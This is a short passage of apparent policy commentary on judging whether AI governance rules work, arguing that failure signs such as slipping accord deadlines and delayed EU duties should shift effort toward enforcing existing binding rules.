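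A year without an AI disaster would be weak evidence that the rules work, because there might have been none without them. Failure is easier to recognise. If the accord's deadlines slip, the EU delays its duties again and the Chinese government learns of the first serious incident from the press, then people who expect advanced AI by 2030 should put less effort into new promises and more into enforcing the few existing binding rules.
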